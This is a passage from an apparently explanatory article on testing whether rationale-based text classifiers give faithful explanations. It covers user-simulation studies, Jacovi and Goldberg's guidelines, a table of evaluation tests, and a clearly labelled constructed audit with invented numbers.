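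With 10% of the words, participants were right 61% of the time from rationales and 63% from random words. Each figure rests on almost 600 answers, so the 2-point difference could easily be chance. It is safe to conclude only that the shortest rationales were no better than random words. Longer rationales did help. At 40% of the words, F1 was 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words. The gains levelled off beyond that length. Earlier studies on the same reviews mostly selected 10% to 30% of the words.

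A short rationale can also mislead. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the model keeps "life-affirming" from a sentence but leaves out the context showing that the writer didn't find the film life-affirming.

The study covers one dataset and one model, and it uses only reviews that the model classified correctly. The workers could therefore succeed by judging sentiment, without learning anything about the model, so the study tests how readable the rationales are. The disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues, which determines the label before it selects words, would probably do very well on this test.

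### Guidelines for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg offer five guidelines in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*:

1. Say whether the evaluation concerns faithfulness or plausibility.
2. Don't ask people to judge the quality of the explanation.
3. Don't use human-provided labels as the standard.
4. Don't accept a claim of inherent interpretability without testing it.
5. Don't take users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness.

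The argument for the ban on human judgement is that anyone able to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. When people rate the phrase about the ruby red-amber colour, they judge whether colour is a good reason for a high score. Their rating would be the same whether the selector had responded to the colour or to "delicious". For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of "correct" explanations to train on.

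Hase and Bansal found some evidence that ratings are a poor substitute even for measuring usefulness. Their participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the participant's accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings had no clear relation to whether the explanation helped.

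Comparing rationales with human annotations can penalize a correct explanation when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose a model gives a beer a low score because it treats "funky" as criticism. "Funky" correctly explains the prediction, but an annotator who liked the beer wouldn't mark it. Tests with an independent evaluator often have the same problem because they measure accuracy against the true labels. Training the evaluator to predict the model's own output would let these tests cover the model's mistakes as well.

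The fourth guideline is still needed. *MIL-BERT* (2026), a text classifier with a selector and a predictor, has the words "explanatory guarantees" in its title. It presents performance guarantees for *idempotent* selectors, which keep the same words when they run again on their own rationale. Idempotence alone doesn't prevent a selector from encoding the label. The selector that signals the label with a full stop or a comma is also idempotent, as long as it leaves any single-symbol input unchanged.

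The last guideline reflects the earlier case of a system that highlights punctuation when its prediction is wrong, which helps users without explaining anything. In a simulation study, people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so the guideline doesn't apply in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation as one way to measure how well an explanation reproduces a model's decisions.

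### An evaluation in order

An evaluation should start with a claim specific enough for a test to refute, such as "changing what the reviewer wrote about taste alters the predicted score for look in fewer than 5% of reviews". "This model is interpretable" is too vague to refute. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible across runs, and able to predict failures. For a rationale model, the claim should also specify whether the rationale explains the classifier, the whole model or the data.

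The table lists the tests that take the least work first, because there is no point in recruiting participants if a model barely beats a classifier trained on random words.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out texts | The classifier gets enough information to predict the label | Full-text classifier, and one trained on random selections of the same size | Whether the information is in the words or in the mask |
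| Independent evaluator on the rationales | The words alone support the label | Short fragments known to contain good evidence | A selector that decides first and then picks typical words |
| Label from the mask alone | The positions of the words do not reveal the label | Length of text and rationale alone | Codes in the choice of words, and whether the classifier uses the positions |
| Planted evidence | The selector shows the words that determine the label | The same design trained on unaltered data | Behaviour on natural, scattered evidence |
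| Rewording outside the rationale | Unselected words do not affect the prediction | The same number of changes inside the rationale | Changes that nobody tried |
| Simulation by users | Rationales help people predict the model | The same examples without rationales, or with random words | Whether a useful rationale is also faithful |
| Several seeds and selection rates | The result holds for the design, not just for one run | Identical data and settings | Flaws that all runs share |

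The accuracies have to come from held-out texts because a network can memorise arbitrary selections, as Liu and colleagues found when they trained one on random words. The random-selection baseline measures how well randomly chosen words predict the label at a given rationale length. If random words already give 80% accuracy, a rationale model's 85% is little evidence that it selects words well.

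The rewording test should record changes in the prediction as well as in the rationale, because a changed prediction is the strongest evidence against the whole-model reading. Evaluators can add deletion scores for comparison with older papers if they specify which network is being scored. Agreement with human annotations belongs in the evaluation only if the claim is about the data or readability.

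An evaluation should test several selection rates, because a design may be acceptable at 40% and misleading at 5%. Readers in Shen and colleagues' study gained from longer rationales, and tight limits on length make selectors more likely to encode the label in their choice of words. Evaluations commonly use five random seeds, and the spread of the results matters as much as the average. Someone who plans to use one particular trained model has to test that model, since a good average over five others doesn't show that it works well.

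### A constructed audit

The following example is constructed, with invented numbers. An auditor tests a rationale model on 1,000 held-out reviews, half of them positive:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the full text | 88% |
| Rationale model | 87% |
| Independent evaluator, given the same rationales | 64% |
| Network that sees only the mask | 71% |
| Chance | 50% |

The rationale model scores 87%, one point below the full-text model. This shows only that the classifier's input, the words together with their positions, is enough to predict the label. It does not establish that the rationales contain nearly all the evidence, though a paper that reported only this comparison might say so.

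The 71% means that the mask depends on something related to the label, since the margin of error with 1,000 reviews is only about 3 points. The figure is also realistic. Jacovi and Goldberg got 69.1% on film reviews, where chance was 50%, when they predicted the 2016 design's decisions from its masks. The cause may be harmless, such as complaints being longer than praise. The auditor can check this by training a network only on the lengths of the review and the rationale. If that network also gets 70%, length explains most of the result, whereas 52% would mean that the positions themselves contain information about the label.

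The gap between 87% and 64% is the more serious finding, but it has two possible explanations. The classifier may be using a code that the evaluator never learned, or the evaluator may be bad at reading short fragments. Either way, the classifier gets at least 230 reviews right that the evaluator gets wrong (87% minus 64%). Reading some of the rationales for those reviews is an easy next step. Rationales full of clear praise and complaints would point to a weak evaluator, while commas and stray nouns would point to a code.

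Three further checks can rule out a weak evaluator:

- *Match the fragments.* Retrain the evaluator on masks taken from other reviews, as Puli and colleagues do.
- *Test it on good evidence.* Give it phrases that annotators marked, cut to the same number of words and similarly scattered. The human marks serve here only to check the evaluator, not to judge the rationale.
- *Try stronger networks.* Train several evaluators with different seeds and architectures, and use the best one.

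Suppose the best evaluator reaches 84% accuracy on the annotators' phrases but only 66% on the rationales. It can evidently classify from short evidence, so the rationales must contain little evidence, and most of the model's accuracy must come from the selection itself. In that case, the selected words do not explain the model's predictions.

Suppose instead that the retrained evaluator scores 85% using the rationales. The gap has almost closed, so the words are good evidence. The selector could still have determined the label before choosing them, and the rewording test is a better way to check for that.

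None of these numbers directly measures whether the classifier uses the positions. To test this, the auditor can keep the selected words in order but move them to the positions of another review's mask with the same number of words, preferably one from the opposite class. The positions matter little if the predictions stay with the words, but if many predictions flip, the classifier has been using the mask. Moving words to masks from the same class controls for the disruption caused by combinations of words and positions that are new to the classifier.

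The auditor should then repeat the audit with other seeds. A 20-point gap in only one of five runs would suggest an accident of training, while a similar gap in all five would suggest a problem with the design or its selection rate.
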